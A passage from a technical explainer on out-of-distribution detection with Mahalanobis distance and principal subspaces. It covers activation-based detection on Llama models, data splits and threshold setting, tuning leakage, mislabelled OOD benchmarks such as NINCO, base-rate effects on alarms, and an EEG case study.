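The main experiments described each text by nine numbers that summarize how its activations change across layers. They then ranked new texts by Mahalanobis distance, fitted to 200 to 250 ordinary texts. Estimation error should be small with so few dimensions. Yet on hate speech, after matching for length, the AUROC was 44.4%, meaning that a hateful text looked more ordinary than a harmless one more often than not. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 64.4% with the same nine numbers, so they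 contained useful information.

The hateful texts were centred farther from the reference mean but clustered more tightly. A group's average squared distance from that mean is the squared distance of its centre plus the sum of its variances. Ordinary texts are described by nine numbers, each with variance 1, so their average is 9. If another group's centre has a squared distance of 1 and its variances are each 0.7, its average is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, so most of its members look unremarkable. When Saghir artificially widened the hate-speech cluster to match the spread of the ordinary texts, the AUROC rose to 54.5%.

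Rankings were also below chance for ironic tweets (43.5%) and for a separate collection of toxic comments (46.7%), but spam remained detectable at 74.2%. Ten earlier evaluations showed no other clear reversals. The experiments used summary numbers, so they do not show how often this problem occurs with full activation vectors.

### Does each text use its own subspace?

If different texts used different directions, a single principal subspace would serve a general-purpose detector badly. The pseudonymous researcher tailcalled (2024), in *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, looked for such differences in four steps:

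1. Run Llama 3 8B on a text and stack the vectors from all tokens and layers into one matrix.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to order the directions by how strongly the text uses them.
3. Run the model again, but let each layer write only to the first *n* directions.
4. Find the *n* at which the model predicts the text as well as it did without the restriction.

The subspace for a short passage about the meaning of life contained 1,886 of 4,096 directions. Across four texts, the overlap between any two subspaces was within about 1% of the overlap expected for random subspaces of the same sizes. For example, two random 2,000-dimensional subspaces would share about 977 dimensions (2,000 × 2,000/4,096). In a larger run with 1,291 texts that the model generated, even the least-used direction was in the subspaces of about half the texts.

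This is weak evidence that each text has its own subspace. The passage has only about 70 tokens, so with 32 layers the matrix has roughly 2,300 rows and can span at most that many directions. A result near 2,000 may therefore reflect the length of the text as much as the model. The method also mixes layers that may use the same direction differently, and it ranks directions by size, which favours massive activations. The researcher calls the finding "kind of a null result". Most of the generated texts were mathematics exercises.

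The measurements by Wang, Ge and colleagues are stronger evidence on a narrower question, whether all texts share one subspace of 2,000 dimensions. If they did, about 2,000 directions should have been enough in the prediction test, but it took nearly twice as many. Texts may use different subspaces, or each text may use most of the space. A direct check for a particular application is to fit the principal subspace to half of the reference prompts and compare the residuals of the two halves. If the held-out half has much larger residuals, the subspace describes the prompts used to fit it better than it describes the application.

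## Testing a detector and setting its alarm threshold

Testing a detector on inputs used to build it does not show how well it works on new ones. A fair test needs separate data for fitting the subspace and density, for choosing *k*, for setting the alarm threshold, and for the test itself.

### Four sets of data

The procedure has four steps, each with inputs that no earlier step has used:

1. Compute the mean, the principal components and the density from the activation vectors of ordinary training inputs.
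2. Compare values of *k* on held-out ordinary inputs and, where they exist, on OOD inputs reserved for tuning.
3. Freeze the detector, score fresh ordinary inputs and pick the threshold that gives an acceptable false alarm rate. This step needs no OOD inputs.
4. Score the remaining ordinary inputs, along with kinds of OOD input that played no part in step 2.

The sets should not share sources either. Frames from one video or scans of one patient resemble each other, so a random split would put near-copies into all four sets. Splitting by video or by patient avoids this.

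Benchmarks usually skip step 3. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues train on 50,000 images, tune on 1,000 of the test images and test on the other 9,000. They don't need a separate set for choosing the threshold because FPR95 uses a threshold computed from the test scores. FPR95 therefore measures how a detector performs with exactly the right threshold, which a user can only approximate.

### A threshold from the fitting data raises too many alarms

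With 5,000 Gaussian vectors at width 512, the inflation described earlier raises the average squared Mahalanobis distance from 512 for the fitting vectors to about 570 for new ordinary ones. This increase of about 58, or 11%, is larger than the standard deviation within each group, which is 30 to 40. A threshold that flags 5% of the fitting vectors is about 563, so it flags more than half of new ordinary inputs. With *k* = 29, the false alarm rate would stay close to 5%.

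Neural collapse, which occurs mainly on the training images, can widen the gap further.

Fresh inputs solve both problems. If the alarm threshold is the *r*-th highest score among *n* fresh inputs, the expected false alarm rate is *r*/(*n* + 1), whatever the distribution of the scores. With 999 inputs, a threshold at the 50th highest score gives an expected rate of 5%, and the true rate varies from one set of 999 to another with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. For an expected rate of 0.1%, the threshold would be the highest score and the standard deviation would be as large as the rate itself, so low false alarm rates require many fresh inputs.

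### Choosing *k* on the test inputs inflates the result

In the earlier example with two kinds of OOD input, the AUROC was about 90% for one kind with *k* = 10 and nearly 100% for the other with *k* = 512. Someone who used the test results to pick the best *k* for each kind could publish both figures, but no single detector achieves both. Ben Ammar and colleagues selected *k* this way for NECO.

Chance also inflates the best result. If 20 settings are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent error of one point, the highest measurement will be about 1.9 points too high. Errors are similar for neighbouring values of *k*, so a search over *k* inflates the result less.

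Zhang and colleagues report that several earlier papers, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, tuned their parameters on test samples. In their own benchmark, Zhang and colleagues reserve OOD images from classes that do not appear in the OOD test sets and use these for tuning. For the CIFAR networks, they use 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes. Other Tiny ImageNet classes form one of the near-OOD test sets, so the tuning images still resemble some of the test images.

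Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that the choice of tuning images could change which detector ranked highest. It affected even a nearest-neighbour detector, whose only setting is the number of neighbours. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this detector's AUROC for iNaturalist was 63.8% after tuning on random noise and 86.0% after tuning on classes held out from the training data.

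The held-out classes come from a procedure that needs no OOD collection at all:

1. Remove some training classes at random and train a new network on the rest.
2. Treat the removed classes as OOD inputs and score them with each setting of the detector.
3. Repeat with other random classes, and keep the setting with the best average result.
4. Use that setting with the original network.

This procedure takes considerable computation, since Mondal and colleagues used 50 combinations of removed classes for CIFAR-10 alone. Removed classes also resemble near-OOD inputs more than far ones. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, a detector with seven settings reached 82.7% for near OOD and 90.0% for far OOD when tuned this way, compared with 82.2% and 93.2% when tuned on the benchmark's OOD images. None of the five detectors in the study uses PCA, but the same procedure could be used to choose *k*.

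### Reporting the choice

An AUROC reported at only one *k* doesn't show how much the result depends on that choice. A plot of AUROC against *k* for each OOD set, with the value chosen in advance marked, shows whether other values would have given similar results.

The OOD sets should be unrelated to one another, because a detector that does well on one can fail on another. *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) tested 296 vision transformers on the photographs in NINCO and on simple synthetic images. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance worked best with networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with an FPR95 below 30%. On the synthetic images, its results depended on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. Among the ImageNet-21K networks that divide images into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, most had an FPR95 near zero with the lower of two rates, but none got below 30% with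 the higher one.

With several OOD sets, one can use each in turn for tuning and test on the others. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) does this in two of its three use cases. It repeats every evaluation ten times with newly drawn tuning and test samples.

Retraining the network also changes the result. Zhang and colleagues measured a near-OOD AUROC of 84.2% for the Mahalanobis distance over three training runs on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard deviation for the softmax baseline was 0.25 points. A single run could therefore make the Mahalanobis distance look several points better or worse than it usually is.

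A confidence interval covers the remaining uncertainty from the limited number of test images. If a detector accepts a share *p* of *n* OOD images, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, give the standard error as

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a rate measured on 655 images is at most 1.95 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends less than 3.9 points either way. This calculation treats the threshold and the network as fixed, so the repeated training runs are still necessary.

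### OOD test sets full of known objects

A test can follow all these rules and still mislead if its images have the wrong labels. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, searched 11 popular OOD collections for objects that belong to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They looked through 400 random images from each and left out the unclear cases. These are the shares for seven of the collections:

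| OOD collection | Images that show an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some classes overlapped by definition, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, the overlapping object was incidental, such as a plate beside a table knife.

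A detector gets a worse score for correctly accepting images that are labelled OOD but show known objects. If these make up a share *c* of the OOD images and the detector accepts 95% of them, its measured FPR95 is 0.95*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*, where *f* is the rate on genuine OOD images. For Species, even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of 54%. Detectors with true rates of 50% and 30% would measure 76% and 67%, which shrinks the difference by more than half. If the weaker detector misses small background objects and accepts only 70% of the mislabelled images, its measured rate falls to 61%, and it ranks above the stronger one.

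Bitterwolf and colleagues observed the first effect on a vision transformer. Removing the mislabelled images from the Species sample lowered the FPR95 by 25.6 points for the softmax baseline and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance, which was the better detector.

They then built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves, using a display of the five ImageNet classes that a network ranked most likely as a memory aid. They removed any image that showed, or might have shown, an object from an ImageNet class.

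Detectors ranked differently on NINCO than on the older collections. For one vision transformer, the best detector changed from ViM to the Mahalanobis distance, and the relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second. NINCO also contains different kinds of images from the older collections, so cleaning may not explain the whole change.

Results also varied widely between NINCO's classes. The best detector had an average FPR95 of 27.5%, but it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions. Because a detector tends to do similarly well or badly on images of the same class, a confidence interval that treats all 5,879 images as independent is too narrow for predicting results on new classes.

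### What newer benchmarks do

Zhang and colleagues include NINCO among their near-OOD sets for ImageNet, but they average its results with those for SSB-Hard, where two fifths of the sampled images showed known objects. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) takes its images from a larger version of ImageNet, with classes picked by hand to avoid ambiguity and needless differences in style. Many recent detectors lost their advantage on these images because they had responded more to changes in style than to unfamiliar objects.

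The ordinary images can also have wrong labels. An earlier project relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these and found that 962 did show an ImageNet object, 980 remained unclear, and 655 showed an identifiable object from outside ImageNet, although benchmarks had been counting them as ordinary images.

Those 655 images became a new OOD set. On a large EVA02 transformer, the best of 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 16.9% for NINCO, 18.8% for ImageNet-OOD and 65.0% for the new set. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the test results determined which detector was best. The new images are unusually hard because people had once accepted them as examples of ImageNet classes.

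### Most alarms are false when unusual inputs are rare

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, of which 1,000 are unusual. The detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and catches 70% of the unusual inputs:

- false alarms: 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950
- true alarms: 1,000 × 0.70 = 700

Only 700 of 50,650 alarms are right, or 1.4%. In general, if a share π of inputs is unusual, the detector catches a share *t* of them and the false alarm rate is *a*, the share of alarms that are right is

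$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)a}$$

The detector does fairly well by the usual measure, AUROC, which is about 94% if the scores of ordinary and unusual inputs follow equally wide bell curves.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes the detector miss more unusual inputs. To make half of the alarms right while still catching 700 unusual inputs, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.07%. With the same bell curves, a threshold high enough to reach that rate would catch only about 15% of the unusual inputs. It would produce roughly 700 false alarms and 150 true ones, so about 18% of alarms would be right. The choice of threshold should therefore depend on how many alarms people can check in a day and how much harm a missed input could do.

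### A test on brain recordings

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested detectors on electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Their network classified two-second segments from 19 electrodes as normal or abnormal. They kept all of each person's segments in the same split.

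The OOD inputs were test recordings disturbed in ways that could happen in a clinic, such as a wrong sampling rate or swapped electrodes. Each disturbed segment also has an undisturbed version, so a difference in score between the two can come only from the disturbance.

The Mahalanobis detector used class means and a shared covariance matrix from validation recordings, with 0.00001 added to each variance to stabilise the inverse. The table compares it with two scores from the classifier's output and with SITN (Signal in the Noise). SITN uses a separate generative model to convert a recording into what should be Gaussian noise, then tests whether the result looks like such noise. These are AUROC values in percent for one setting of each disturbance:

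| Disturbance | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 38.3 | 45.1 | 65.4 | 98.9 |
| All electrodes shuffled | 52.6 | 39.1 | 77.5 | 94.2 |
| Different reference electrode | 51.7 | 43.5 | 85.1 | 99.8 |
| Slow waves removed (below 8 Hz) | 44.6 | 68.4 | 28.5 | 87.2 |
| Fast waves removed (above 15 Hz) | 51.1 | 53.6 | 54.1 | 99.0 |

The distance was the best of the three classifier-based scores in the first three rows. It was close to chance when fast waves were missing and far below chance when slow waves were missing, where its performance worsened as the filter got stronger. Removing slow waves may weaken the signal and move the activation vectors towards the centre of the ordinary ones, although the study did not test this explanation.

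SITN beat the distance on every disturbance at every strength. It works on the recordings themselves, which may contain information that the classifier's activations have lost.

Bomatter and Gouk also tested SITN with a threshold set to raise false alarms on 1% of the validation segments. It flagged 1.5% of the ordinary test segments, which came from other people. They then mixed ordinary segments with an equal number at the doubled sampling rate. The classifier was right on 67.5% of the mixture, and on 80.7% of the segments that SITN accepted. Rejecting segments with low softmax confidence instead raised accuracy only to 69.3%. On undisturbed segments, however, the softmax rule raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8% by rejecting ambiguous segments, while SITN, which detects unfamiliar ones, had almost no effect.

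### Common failures and how to check for them

A detector that passes its final test can still fail later if the ordinary data drift. Zhang and colleagues simulated drift by adding corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles and new photographs of ImageNet's classes to the ordinary test images. The softmax baseline's near-OOD AUROC on a ResNet-50 fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Classification accuracy also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%, so some alarms on drifted images are useful warnings.

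The table lists this failure with four that can appear before deployment.

| Failure | Visible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Singular covariance matrix | Some eigenvalues are zero or tiny, and scores change greatly with the pseudoinverse's tolerance. | Compare *k* with the number of fitting vectors, then repeat with shrinkage or a smaller *k*. |
| *k* too small | One kind of OOD input has an AUROC near 50%, although its residuals are unusual. | Score the residual separately and plot AUROC against *k* for each tuning set. |
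| *k* too large | Held-out ordinary inputs have much larger distances than the fitting vectors, or near-OOD detection worsens as *k* grows. | Refit on half of the data and see whether the ranking of inputs changes. |
| Wrong layer | AUROC stays near or below 50% at every *k*, while another layer does better. | Repeat the tuning step at several layers, and include simple synthetic inputs. |
| Drift in ordinary data | The share of inputs that raise alarms climbs over weeks, but people who check them find mostly ordinary inputs. | Label a random sample of recent inputs, then reset the threshold on the ordinary ones and refit if alarms remain concentrated in one group. |
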